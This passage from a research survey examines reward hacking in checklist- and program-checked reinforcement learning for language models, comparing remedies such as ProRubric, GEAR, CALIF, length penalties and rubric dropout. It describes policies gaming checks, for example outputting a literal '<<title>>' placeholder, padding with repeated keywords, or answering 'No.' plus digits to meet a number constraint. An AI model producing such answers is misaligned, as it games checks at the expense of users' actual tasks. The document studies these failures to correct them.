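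Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The best outcome is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement, the optimum is about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1. The total falls no further because the values are squared, so pushing diversity below zero would use up part of the 100 instead of freeing more of it. This departs from the theorem's assumption that lowering an attribute always frees resources for the others.

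With checklists, the obvious shared resource is the length of the answer. If an answer has a length limit, each sentence that meets an item takes space from something the list omits. Mahmoud and colleagues limited answers to 2,000 tokens in training, but the untrained model's answers averaged about 500 tokens, assuming four characters per token. The policy could therefore add a lot of listed content without removing anything, so for much of training the limit can't have forced the trade-off that the theorem requires.

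The theorem fits better if conciseness is the omitted attribute. Each added sentence makes an answer less concise, so content competes with conciseness, and conciseness fell the most of any quality. Correctness fits less well, because a true sentence needn't be longer than a false one. A policy that makes more claims may include some in which it has less confidence, but the theorem's model doesn't directly represent this.

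The harms also differ in severity, since a padded answer wastes the reader's time but a wrong dose can injure a patient. The theorem's low floor is therefore most plausible for correctness, the attribute that competes least for space.

Two other assumptions hold only in part. A checklist score stops rising once an answer meets every item, so sacrificing other qualities beyond that point earns no reward. The medical policy met only 42.5% of presence items by weight at the end, so it was still far from that point. The theorem also assumes optimisation is carried to its limit, but a developer stops training after a fixed number of steps. The theorem therefore gives reason to expect that omitted qualities will suffer when they compete with listed ones, but no way to predict how much in a particular run.

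### Instructions checked by programs

The problem takes a simpler form when programs check the items. For example, a prompt may contain a task and a few constraints, such as a word limit or a required keyword. If the programs check only the constraints, the reward works like a checklist that is judged almost perfectly but has no item about the task.

*IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request for a blog title in double angle brackets. A program that looks for the brackets will also accept the literal placeholder `<<title>>`. The paper reports three other common tricks: empty list entries, letters or words repeated to reach a required count, and section markers copied without the sections.

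Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, trained policies with GRPO on rewards from such programs. One prompt is a question about how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, and it requires at least 972 words, several highlighted sections, four keywords, and the word "interview" at least five times. The trained model's answer repeats the required words in bold over and over and never works out a price. These constraints are artificial, and Pyatkin and colleagues admit that some in their set are, but a real user who added them would still want the price.

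GPT-4.1 rated the trained model lower than the model before training when it judged how well the answers carried out the task, ignoring the constraints. The programs scored the trained model higher.

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, found the same pattern in much stronger models. In one test, DeepSeek V4 Pro was asked for an explanation that included exactly five numbers. It answered with only the word "No." and the digits 0 to 4, which passed the check. Three judge models rated the quality of this answer 2.0 out of 10 on average, compared with 9.3 for the model's answer to the same request without the constraint. Among the models they tested, those that met more constraints tended to give worse answers.

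Comparing finished models can't show that the reward caused this, because developers train them on many tasks at once. Yoon and colleagues therefore trained five configurations of small models (1.7 to 8 billion parameters) using only program checks as the reward. The average share of IFBench prompts they passed rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while judged quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96. On prompts where a model failed the check before training and passed it afterwards, quality fell by 2.05 points.

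These models also did badly on three benchmarks that use checklists, AdvancedIF, FollowBench and ComplexBench. Yoon and colleagues found that the trained models beat their starting points on only 14 of 45 measures. A checklist that includes items about the task can therefore detect neglect that a format check misses, and is a better reward than format checks alone.

### Whether the judges favor brevity

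Most of the evidence that quality fell comes from checklist-free judges, which may simply score short answers higher. The prompt that Mahmoud and colleagues used gives some reason to suspect this, because it lists conciseness as one of five qualities. It also instructs the judge to score a response with many points, several of them wrong, below a shorter one that is fully accurate.

The correctness rating also depends on length, because it counts errors. An answer gets 7 for no errors, 5 for one or two, 3 for three or four, and 1 for five or more. Suppose a tenth of a model's claims are false. An answer with 20 claims then has two errors and gets a 5, while one with 40 claims has four errors and gets a 3, although its claims are just as reliable.

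In the extracted claims, answers that met more presence items tended to contain more false claims, but not a larger share of them (a correlation of −0.01). After training, answers also met the checklist items on true statements slightly more often. The fall of 0.85 in correctness therefore doesn't establish that individual claims became less reliable. For a patient, however, the number of false claims may matter more than their share, since any one of them could cause harm.

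Other results count against simply preferring shorter answers. Judge models often favor long answers, but in Yoon and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol gave low ratings both to very short answers and to long, repetitive ones. Training Qwen3-1.7B on program checks shortened its average answer from 485 to 152 tokens, and its quality rating fell from 3.98 to 2.16. In another run, with an added bonus for text that the original model considered likely as an answer to the request, the policy learned to repeat itself. Answers grew to 1,677 tokens, and the rating fell to 1.91.

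But its prompt rewarded depth and didn't mention conciseness, so this result doesn't rule out an effect from Mahmoud and colleagues' prompt. The judges' preference for the untrained medical model probably reflects real padding and drift in the trained model's answers, but a different prompt could have produced a much smaller margin. Removing conciseness from the prompt, or cutting the trained model's answers to the length of the untrained model's, would test this. It would also help to ask patients and doctors, because all of these judges are language models.

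### Adding absence items

Adding checklist items that penalise errors and padding did not raise the score in tests by Li and colleagues or by Gunjal and colleagues. This seems to count against using such items as a remedy if checklists reward too much content.

However, both groups measured the effect on HealthBench, where presence items carry 76.1% of the weight by Mahmoud and colleagues' count. A policy that wrote shorter answers with fewer errors could lose more points for missing content than it gained for accuracy, so these tests are poorly suited to showing the benefit that absence items are meant to bring. Comparing the same policies without a checklist would be more informative.

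Li and colleagues' explanation, that judges are inaccurate on negative items, still points to a real difficulty. An item that checks for the absence of a specific fault is fairly easy to judge, but it covers only a fault that is already known. A broader item leaves more to the judge's discretion.

Absence items, which forbid something, also need enough weight. If a checklist has 30 equally weighted items and one of them forbids false claims, adding a paragraph that meets two more items but contains a false claim still raises the score. After the answer fails that item, more false claims don't lower the score. But too much weight on absence items would reward saying very little, since an empty answer contains no mistakes.

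### Adding a general quality score

Another response is to keep the specific checks and add a score for the whole answer. Guo and colleagues use a judge that infers the user's intent and checks whether the answer achieves it. An answer earns a reward of 1 only if it passes this check and all the others. To measure the effect, they wrote trap instructions that invite known tricks and held those instructions out of training. The policy used the tricks on 14.5% of the traps without the intent check and 7.6% with it. The traps detect only tricks that the researchers anticipated, so the real rate may be higher in both cases.

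Pyatkin and colleagues used a reward model instead. They adjust any positive reward from the programs, adding 1 if the reward model scores the answer above 7 and subtracting 0.5 otherwise. With a program reward of 1, an answer that meets its constraint and reads well gets 2, one that only meets the constraint gets 0.5, and one that misses it gets 0. The table shows the results for an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model.

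| Training signal | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Programs | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Programs and reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The reward model prevented most of the loss on AlpacaEval. Pyatkin and colleagues describe the combined policy as scoring slightly lower on following instructions, but it kept only about a quarter of the gain on IFBench. The comparison isn't exact, since the combined run may have been shorter and sampled fewer answers per prompt.

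Yoon and colleagues' method, CALIF, needs no second judge. It uses the average log-probability per token, ℓ, that the original model assigns to an answer when it sees the request without the constraints. Before training, the original model writes one answer to the request with its constraints and another to the request alone. Their values, $\ell_0$ and $\ell_1$, mark the ends of an acceptable range. If $v$ is the share of constraints met, the reward is

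$$r = \begin{cases} v & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0 \\ v + 0.1 & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \text{ and } v > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } \ell > \ell_1 \text{ or } v = 0. \end{cases}$$

The lower limit withholds the bonus from answers that fit the request less well than the original model's did. The upper limit removes the incentive to write repetitive, highly predictable text. The method resembles a remedy in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, where the machine must keep every omitted attribute at its starting value, so any gain in the machine's objective also benefits the person.

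Averaged over the five configurations, CALIF raised the share of IFBench prompts passed from 27.0% to 34.6%, while quality rose slightly, from 4.51 to 4.59. Program checks alone raised that share by more than twice as much. Yoon and colleagues also tried replacing the likelihood range with a bonus from a 30-billion-parameter judge. In the two configurations they tested, this led to higher quality than CALIF but fewer constraints met. The bonus used the same prompt as the quality ratings, which probably helped its quality score.

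It is unclear how well CALIF would carry over to checklists, because it depends on separating the request from its constraints, and most checklist items describe the task itself. An overall judge is easier to add, but it gives the policy a second judge to exploit and brings back the weakness that checklists were meant to correct. For example, it can give full marks to a garbled translation.

### Penalising length

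A length penalty takes less compute and needs no judgment. A developer could subtract a fixed amount from the checklist score for every 1,000 characters, which would in effect add conciseness to the list.

We can estimate from Mahmoud and colleagues' figures how large such a penalty would have to be. On prompts like those in training, the medical policy's checklist score rose by 13.5 points out of 100 while its answers grew by 3,692 characters, or about 3.7 points per 1,000 characters. A penalty of 4 points per 1,000 characters would have cancelled the whole gain. On HealthBench, the score rose by 9.6 points and answers grew by 1,377 characters, so the same penalty would have left about 4 points of improvement. A policy trained with the penalty would behave differently, and might learn to meet the same items in fewer words.

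The right length varies by task. A translation needs no more words than the original, while a patient with several symptoms may need a long reply. GRPO partly allows for this because it compares only answers to the same prompt. But where the checklist scores are close, a strong length penalty would favor the shortest answer, and a policy could shorten its answers by dropping a warning that has little weight in the checklist.

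A length penalty would also do harm where the reward already favors answers that are too short. Yoon and colleagues' small model shortened its answers by two thirds when only programs checked them, and a length penalty would have further rewarded it for leaving out the task.

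## When easy items make up for missing the decisive one

A weighted sum lets points earned on one item make up for points lost on another, so an answer can miss the requirement that matters most and still score well. This can happen even when that requirement is on the checklist and the judge marks every item correctly.

If the four items that a person might write for the landlord email have equal weights, a friendly note that meets only the last three scores the same as a blunt email that meets only the first three. The note gets this score even though it leaves out the request for the repair, which is the decisive item.

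| Item | Blunt email | Friendly note |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the landlord to repair the heating before Friday | yes | no |
| Says the heating has been off since Monday | yes | yes |
| Says when someone will be home | yes | yes |
| Is polite | no | yes |
| Score, weighted sum | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Score, first three items must hold together | 0.75 | 0.25 |

With a weighted sum, both emails score 0.75, and GRPO would treat them alike. In the last row, the first three items form a group worth 0.75, which an email earns only by meeting all three. The blunt email still scores 0.75, and the note falls to 0.25.

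Grouping can also lower the score of a good answer. A polite email that asks for the repair and says when someone will be home, but doesn't mention Monday, falls from 0.75 to 0.25, the same score as the note. This happens because grouping makes every item in the group as indispensable as the request.

### Why training favors easy items

With a weighted sum, the expected score is the weighted average of the policy's probabilities of meeting each item. On the four-item list, raising any one of these probabilities by 0.1 adds 0.025 to the expected score, however hard the item is. In a medical example from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, correctly deciding how urgently a patient needs care can add as much to the score as reminding the patient to drink water, but the decision takes clinical reasoning that a small model often lacks, and the reminder takes almost none. This suggests that the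 reward favors learning the easy items, but it doesn't prove that training will lead to that.

Grouping changes these incentives. Suppose the policy's messages mention Monday 90% of the time, include when someone will be home 90% of the time, and request the repair 20% of the time, all independently. A small increase in the probability of the request now raises the expected reward by 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.61, times that increase, compared with 0.25 times under the sum. The same increase for the mention of Monday raises it by only 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.9, or about 0.14, times the increase, because the request is usually missing and the mention earns nothing without it.

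*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an item's influence depends on both its weight and the gap between the judge's average scores for answers that do and don't meet it. Giving the request more weight, the obvious alternative, therefore only partly determines its influence.

Suppose a judge scores items from 0 to 100. On each of the three easy items, it gives 95 when an email meets the item and 5 when it doesn't. On the request, it gives the blunt email 60 and the friendly note 40, because the note strongly implies that something needs repairing. With equal weights, the blunt email now averages about 64 and the note about 81. The judge still scores the blunt email higher on the request, but by too little to affect the result much.

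Fan and colleagues tried using correct labels to rescale the scores so that every item had the same gap. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the share of answer groups ranked entirely correctly on one dataset fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because stretching a small gap also magnifies the judge's random errors. Their method instead limits how far any one item can separate two answers. But they define a correct ranking as one that puts the answer meeting more items first, so the method doesn't fix the problem of a missed decisive item. The blunt email and the friendly note are equally good by that definition.

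### Higher coverage, worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested whether offsetting does harm in practice. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on RubricHub's medical checklists, using a weighted sum of yes/no verdicts from the model Doubao-mini as the reward. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then graded the trained model's answers on two sets of HealthBench items. The paper's coverage score uses the items written for each conversation. Its appropriateness score uses 34 general items on which physicians agreed, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

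Averaged over three training runs, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. An 8-billion-parameter policy showed the same pattern. A developer who watched only coverage would have thought the training was successful. When the researchers repeated the runs and saved checkpoints, they found that much of the decline came early, with appropriateness on a sample of prompts falling from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 steps.

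One test prompt reads, in full, "My baby has a fever." The trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' items for the case. One item requires the answer to recommend care with enough urgency, without being alarmist or burying the referral in text. The other requires what a frightened parent needs first, which is either questions about the facts that determine whether the baby needs emergency care or an explanation of what to do in each likely situation.

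All three judges found that appropriateness fell, but their estimates of the fall vary widely. The largest was 28 points, from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, compared with 19 from GPT-5.6-luna and only 8 from Doubao-lite, which is from the same family as the training judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agrees with physicians almost as well as they agree with one another (balanced F1 of 0.62 versus 0.65).

### Making items hold together

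The researchers' remedy is called ProRubric. Before training, a model sorts each list's items into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation, such as ruling out emergencies, investigating the cause and deciding where the patient should go. If $c_j$ is 1 when an answer complies with item $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $W_g$ is the total weight of the items in group $g$, the score is

$$r = \frac{\sum_g W_g \prod_{j \in g} c_j}{\sum_g W_g}.$$

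The product of the item scores in a group is 1 only if the answer meets every item. In practice, the model rewrites each group as a short paragraph, and the judge gives a single verdict on whether the answer satisfies it. Each paragraph ends with a failure clause, which names a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that fails the whole group regardless of what else the answer contains.

In one training prompt, a patient has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric turns the 32 original items into four groups:

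| Group | Weight |
|---|---|
| Recognises a possible emergency and sends the patient for urgent assessment | 59 |
| Explains the likely and the dangerous causes | 118 |
| Describes the examination and tests to expect | 36 |
| Communicates clearly | 20 |

Items can no longer offset one another within a group, but passing some groups can still make up for failing another. An answer that never sends the patient for urgent assessment could pass the other three groups and score 174/233, or 0.75. The group for explaining causes has twice the weight of the emergency group, only because the original list had more points for it.

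### Editing answers before training

The researchers also looked for the incentive directly, without training a policy. They took the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts, edited them to imitate what trained policies do, and scored them again. The table shows the average change in reward, in points out of 100. In the middle column, the judge sees the original items in ProRubric's groups and is told that all the items in a group must hold.

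| Edit | Weighted sum | Original items, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a checklist item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the general topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Meet an item in part | +2.2 | +1.1 | +3.3 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

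Under the weighted sum, an answer could lose its key advice, gain an unexplained medical term and score about six points higher. Grouping the items removed the reward for naming things. The needless test barely lowered the score under the sum because no item forbade it, and only ProRubric's failure clauses made the penalty large.

The row on deleted advice is less favorable to grouping. If grouping made the decisive item count for more, deleting the advice should have lowered the score much more than it did under the sum. But the drop was about the same with the original items and only 2.2 points with ProRubric, probably because the untrained model had already failed many of the relevant groups and its score had little room to fall. The test therefore shows that grouping removes the reward for superficial additions, but not that it strongly rewards the right decision.

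### Which changes recover the loss

To find out what caused the fall in appropriateness, the researchers trained more policies, changing one part of the process at a time. Each result for a trained policy is an average of three runs.

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, important items given more weight | 25.3 | 32.0 |
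| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Original items, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Original items, one holistic score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric without most failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping the original items without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, which is good evidence that aggregation contributed to the loss. Tripling the weight of critical items and setting the weight of formatting and duplicate items to zero had no effect, so better weights alone don't look like a solution, although only one set was tested.

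ProRubric did no better than implicit aggregation, which Gunjal and colleagues had already tried. In that method the judge gives one holistic score, without groups or rewriting. With the 8-billion-parameter policy, the holistic score did slightly better, at 47.6 compared with 45.8 for ProRubric. Both methods seem to help because the judge no longer scores each item separately for a formula to add up. A version of ProRubric that gave partial credit for each group reached 36.3, so the strict all-or-nothing rule isn't essential either.

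Every policy trained by reinforcement learning scored below the untrained model on appropriateness, and even the best entries in the table leave about 60% of the loss in place. The researchers present this as a trade-off, since the untrained model's cautious answers miss most of the conversation-specific items. But a 4-billion-parameter model can do well on both measures. Supervised training reached 66.3 on appropriateness, well above the untrained model, with HealthBench coverage about equal to ProRubric's. That policy learned to copy responses released with RubricHub, each the best of six by checklist score. Because it imitated ready-made responses instead of searching for its own, the comparison doesn't isolate reinforcement learning as the cause of the lower appropriateness scores. The supervised policy also lost 5.7 points on MedQA, a test of medical knowledge.

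#### Length and distance from the starting model

The control for length doesn't show that length is harmless, because even the shortened answers were more than twice as long as the untrained model's. Halving the maximum length cut the average answer from about 11,700 characters to 6,800, with almost no effect on appropriateness, but the untrained model averages only 3,000. The test shows only that moderately shorter answers don't help.

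Some other runs suggest that length matters once answers get much shorter. The researchers tested several strengths of a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The strongest penalty brought the weighted-sum policy's answers down to 4,100 characters and raised its appropriateness to 49.3, but coverage rose only to 28.4, so the policy had learned little. ProRubric with a weaker penalty produced answers of 4,900 characters and scored 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage. With the same weaker penalty, the weighted sum scored 27.9 on appropriateness and 27.7 on coverage. Grouping and the penalty seem to work better together than either does alone.

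### Science, dialogue and writing

The researchers ran similar experiments in three other fields. Since the physicians' items apply only to medicine, DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded answers in all four fields on whether they address the main request first, fit the user's situation, avoid unhelpful or repeated material, and separate what is known from what is uncertain. The first two columns of numbers show how the weighted sum responds in the editing test, and the last two show how training changed the new appropriateness score.

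| Field | Naming an item | Adding unrequested substance | Trained with weighted sum | Trained with ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | +7.3 | +22.7 | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −0.8 | +10.8 | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | +2.4 | +17.9 | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +1.3 | +18.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 |

Medical checklists give credit for empty mentions and extra material, and medicine had the largest drop. Science checklists have fewer items, and many require work such as deriving the threshold energy of a reaction. Just naming such a derivation usually earned no credit, so the science policy had to add real content. Its answers became more complete but less focused.

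In dialogue, changing only how the items are aggregated recovered most of the loss. In science, it recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric, which also rewrites the items. The researchers suggest that a judge has trouble assessing several demanding science items at once when they are simply placed side by side.

Writing tasks don't fit the explanation. The weighted sum rewards extra material in them almost as much as in medicine, yet the trained policy improved. The researchers don't explain why. It's possibly because a story or an essay often benefits from more detail, whereas a patient may need one instruction quickly. The untrained model also had its lowest score in writing, so it had more room to improve.

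Whether training made the answers worse depends on the field and the judge. In comparisons without a checklist, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna both favored the untrained model in medicine and the trained one in writing. In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro favored the trained model in 262 of 300 comparisons, while GPT-5.6-luna favored the untrained model in 90% of the comparisons it decided. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded the science answers on separate criteria, the trained model's answers handled the main request as well as the untrained model's but contained far more redundant material. The two judges seem to disagree about whether the extra completeness is worth the reader's time.

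### An outweighed item or a missing one

When judges without a checklist preferred their untrained model, Mahmoud and colleagues attributed the result to incomplete checklists. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the same reversal to how the item scores are combined. The two landlord lists show the difference. The first list omitted the request, so the friendly note met all five items and would score 1.0 however they were grouped. The four-item list includes the request, but the weighted sum lets politeness make up for a missing request.

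In a side experiment that bears on both explanations, the researchers added one item to every checklist, requiring the answer to respond to what the user asked, stay within scope and suit the person asking. The original checklists had no such item. The table gives the medical appropriateness scores with and without the added item.

| Aggregation | Original checklist | With the added item |
|---|---|---|
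| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| One holistic score | 36.7 | 44.1 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |

Adding the item to the weighted sum gained 8.2 points, and replacing the weighted sum with ProRubric gained 10.8. Doing both gained 17.1, nearly the total of the separate gains. The results support both explanations, although the paper emphasises only aggregation. The researchers left the added item out of ProRubric because it is close to what the physicians' items test. For the same reason, it may exaggerate what completing a checklist would achieve in general. They also found that the item mainly discouraged length, and that the training judge often marked it unmet without good reason.

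Offsetting explains why the same items produce better or worse policies depending on how the score combines them, and why a policy earns points for easy mentions while failing harder requirements. It doesn't explain harms that no item covers, such as padding, false statements or needless tests. ProRubric's failure clauses add prohibitions against some of these, so ProRubric is partly a more complete checklist. The reply about the baby's fever also fits the incomplete-checklist explanation fairly well, because it failed an item against burying the referral, and the training checklists generally had no such item.

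Judge error may also explain part of the fall. Before training, Doubao-lite marked an item as met while DeepSeek-V4-Pro marked it as unmet in 27.5% of verdicts on the physicians' items. After training with the weighted sum, this share rose to about 45%. The researchers compared several judges for evaluation, but Doubao-mini supplied the reward in every run, so the policy may have learned to satisfy that judge in particular. A run with a stronger training judge would show how much this contributed.

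### Withholding credit when a prerequisite fails

Grouping treats all the items in a group alike, but dependencies between requirements often run in only one direction. Asking a landlord for a repair is useful even without saying when someone will be home, but giving those times makes little sense without the request. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents such dependencies as a graph. Its method, GEAR, reduces the credit for an item when an answer fails the item's prerequisites.

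A model draws the links from the prompt and the checklist before training. Each link has a factor λ, which is the share of credit an item keeps if its prerequisite fails. Examples from the medical prompt show the three kinds of link:

| Link | λ | Prerequisite | Dependent item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.6 | Suggests a muscle strain from playing soccer | Adds that warm compresses may help |
| Strong | 0.2 | Explains that a potassium level of 3.9 is normal | Concludes that low potassium is an unlikely cause |
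| Activation | 0 | Mentions that the patient is pregnant | Wrongly recommends a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy |

If $p_i$ is the judge's score for item $i$, between 0 and 1, the adjusted score is

$$q_i = p_i \prod_j \left(q_j + (1-q_j)\lambda_{ji}\right),$$

where the product runs over the item's prerequisites. A fully met prerequisite has no effect, and one that fails completely multiplies the score by λ. If the judge is unsure and gives a strong prerequisite 0.5, the dependent item keeps 0.6 of its credit. GEAR then adds up the adjusted scores with their weights as usual.

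GEAR makes the request count for more without making the minor items essential. On the four-item landlord list, suppose the request is a strong prerequisite for mentioning Monday and for saying when someone will be home. The friendly note then scores 0 for the request, 0.2 for each of the two items that depend on it, and 1 for the remaining item, an average of 0.35. The blunt email still scores 0.75. The polite email that asks for the repair but omits Monday also scores 0.75, whereas grouping had reduced its score to 0.25.

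Lv and colleagues trained two policies with GRPO and tested them on medical conversations, writing and legal cases, each with its own checklists. A model larger than the training judge graded the answers. The table gives averages across the three benchmarks and three training runs.

| Aggregation | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Graph, no credit at all if a prerequisite fails | 64.0 | 64.1 |
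| Prerequisites written into the items, then summed | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

GEAR gained six to seven points over the weighted sum. When the researchers placed the links at random, the Qwen policy scored 65.6, so withholding some credit doesn't help by itself. Writing the prerequisites into the items produced about half of GEAR's gain. A developer could get much of the benefit by keeping the weighted sum and writing better items, such as "having asked for the repair, says when someone will be home".

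People also preferred GEAR's answers to the weighted sum's in 72.9% of the comparisons that weren't ties. This result is valuable because nearly all the other evidence comes from language models. Lv and colleagues note that the evaluation measures how well the answers seemed to fit the checklist, not whether experts found them correct. Their benchmark scores also measure something closer to coverage than to appropriateness, and the main comparison doesn't include the untrained models. It is therefore unclear whether GEAR would prevent the fall that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found.

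The graph can also introduce mistakes. Read literally, the pregnancy example cancels the penalty for recommending an unsafe drug whenever the answer fails to mention the pregnancy, so a more careless answer avoids the penalty. The condition should depend on whether the patient is pregnant, not on whether the answer mentions it. A manual check of 180 links found that about 92% were valid, but it didn't measure how many links were missing. A graph also can't restore a requirement that the checklist omits, as Lv and colleagues acknowledge.

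### The cost of strict rules

The strict version of the graph did worse than the weighted sum, probably because of the judge's errors. Under a strict rule, one wrong "no" on a prerequisite removes the credit for everything that depends on it. In 300 cases that people labelled, the strict graph kept only 23% of the credit that dependent items deserved, compared with 65% for GEAR.

The same problem affects large groups. If a judge recognises each met item 95% of the time and its errors are independent, an answer that meets all eight items in a group passes only 66% of the time when the items are judged separately. ProRubric avoids compounding these errors by using one verdict for the whole group, which may be why strict grouping worked better there than in Lv and colleagues' experiment.

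Strict rules also leave fewer distinct scores, which is one reason *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) favors partial credit over a single pass-or-fail check. In the ProRubric experiments, when each medical checklist was merged into a single group, all eight answers to a prompt received the same reward about two thirds of the time, and GRPO could learn nothing from those cases. Compared with using several groups, appropriateness was unchanged at 36.9, but coverage fell from 35.0 to 33.5.

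Under a narrower rule, only failures on the most important items cancel the reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, which deals with questions about images, sets the reward to zero if an answer fails any essential item or only partly meets two or more of them. Additional items count only for answers that pass. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark for agents that carry out banking tasks, gives no reward if an agent fails a mandatory item. *CARE* (2026) cancels the reward only for failures on items written to prevent reward hacking.

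In the landlord email example, making the repair request essential gives the friendly note a score of 0 and leaves the other emails at 0.75. This is the simplest correction, but it works only if the generator recognises which item is decisive and the judge marks that item correctly. The policy also has to ask for the repair at least occasionally, or every email scores 0.

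## Revising and varying the checklist to prevent exploitation

A flawed checklist does more damage as training goes on. With a fixed list, satisfying an item earns the same reward at every step, so once the policy finds an easy way to get credit for an item, training keeps reinforcing that behaviour. Generic items make this worse because they recur across prompts. *Rubric Dropout* gives the example of a policy that opens every answer with a bulleted summary, which earns credit for being well organised whatever the rest of the answer contains.

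To measure the effect, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on RubricHub's medical and science checklists, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded Qwen3-8B's answers to prompts from other benchmarks, using those benchmarks' checklists. The medical prompts were the 1,000 in HealthBench-Hard, and the science prompts were 368 research questions from ResearchQA.

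In medicine, the reference judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell about three points, so the main harm was wasted training. Meanwhile, the training judge's score rose to 72%, and the gap between the two grew from 29 to 44 points. In science, the reference score fell much further, dropping 21.5 points from its peak near step 200 to about 46% at step 600.

A constant bias in either judge couldn't make the two scores diverge like this. Errors in the reference judge that changed along with the policy could explain the divergence, but the answers make that less likely. Late in training, the science answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every one ran to the length limit.

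A fixed list may also stop distinguishing better answers from worse ones. On the training prompts, GPT-4o-mini gave the medical policy an average score of 98% between steps 400 and 600. Li and colleagues found that a 235-billion-parameter model averages only about 60% on RubricHub's lists, so much of that 98% is probably judge error. When nearly every answer scores close to 100%, the small differences that GRPO learns from are more likely to come from tricks or misreadings than from better answers.

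### Removing items at random

*Rubric Dropout* keeps the list as written but changes which items count. The procedure for each prompt is:

1. Choose a random share of the items, such as half, and leave them out of the reward. At least three items always remain.
2. Score all 16 answers to the prompt on the remaining items, using the usual weighted sum.
3. Compute the advantages and update the policy as usual.
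4. Choose a new random subset at the next training step.

All the answers to a prompt have to share the same subset of the checklist, because GRPO compares them with each other. The judge still grades the whole checklist in a single call, so the method needs no extra judging.

In the original landlord example, the friendly note beats the email that asks for the repair only because the note has a subject line. If a step leaves out the items on the subject line and Friday, both emails meet all the remaining items and score 1.0. The note therefore has an advantage only in steps that keep the subject-line item. However, the full list has no item for requesting the repair, so dropout can't teach the policy to ask for it.

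The paper also works out what dropout does to the training signal. Let $w_k$ be the weight of item $k$, and $\delta_k$ the difference between an answer's verdict on that item and the group's average verdict. An answer's lead over its group, $u$, is the sum of $w_k\delta_k$ over the items that count. If each item has an independent probability $f$ of dropping out, then

$$\mathrm{E}[u] = (1-f)\sum_k w_k\delta_k, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[u] = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\delta_k^2.$$

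On average, dropout only shrinks the lead by a constant factor, which GRPO's scaling would cancel. It also adds noise, which is largest when a lead depends on one heavily weighted item. Suppose one answer leads by 4 points on a single item, and another leads by 1 point on each of four items. If each item has a 50% chance of being dropped, both leads average 2 points, but the standard deviation is 2 for the single-item lead and 1 for the broader one. The single-item lead disappears in half of all steps, and the broader lead in one step in 16.

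This noise may slow the learning of narrow tricks more than broad improvement, though the researchers call this an intuition, not an established mechanism. A trick that satisfies one item still raises the average reward, so there is no reason to expect dropout to stop exploitation completely.

#### Dropping similar items together

Removing one item has little effect if another item rewards the same thing. One RubricHub list concerns the age at which children get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. Three of its 16 items reward saying that the injury becomes less common after about age five, and one of these also requires a section titled "Upper Age Limit". If each item has an independent 50% chance of being removed, all three are removed only one time in eight.

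Block dropout treats such items as a unit and removes them all half the time. Before training, a small model turns the text of each item into a vector, and the method groups items whose vectors are close. This requires no judge, but it relies on similar wording, so two differently worded items that reward the same trick would stay in separate groups.

#### How much dropout helps

The table compares using the full checklist with dropping half its items, for the 8-billion-parameter policy. The last row gives the share of all items that the training judge credited but the reference judge rejected, averaged over steps 400 to 600.

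| | Medicine, full list | Medicine, half dropped | Science, full list | Science, half dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak reference score | 31.2 | 31.5 | 67.5 | 69.8 |
| Average, steps 400–600 | 28.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| Wrongly credited items | 40.4 | 37.2 | 37.3 | 29.5 |

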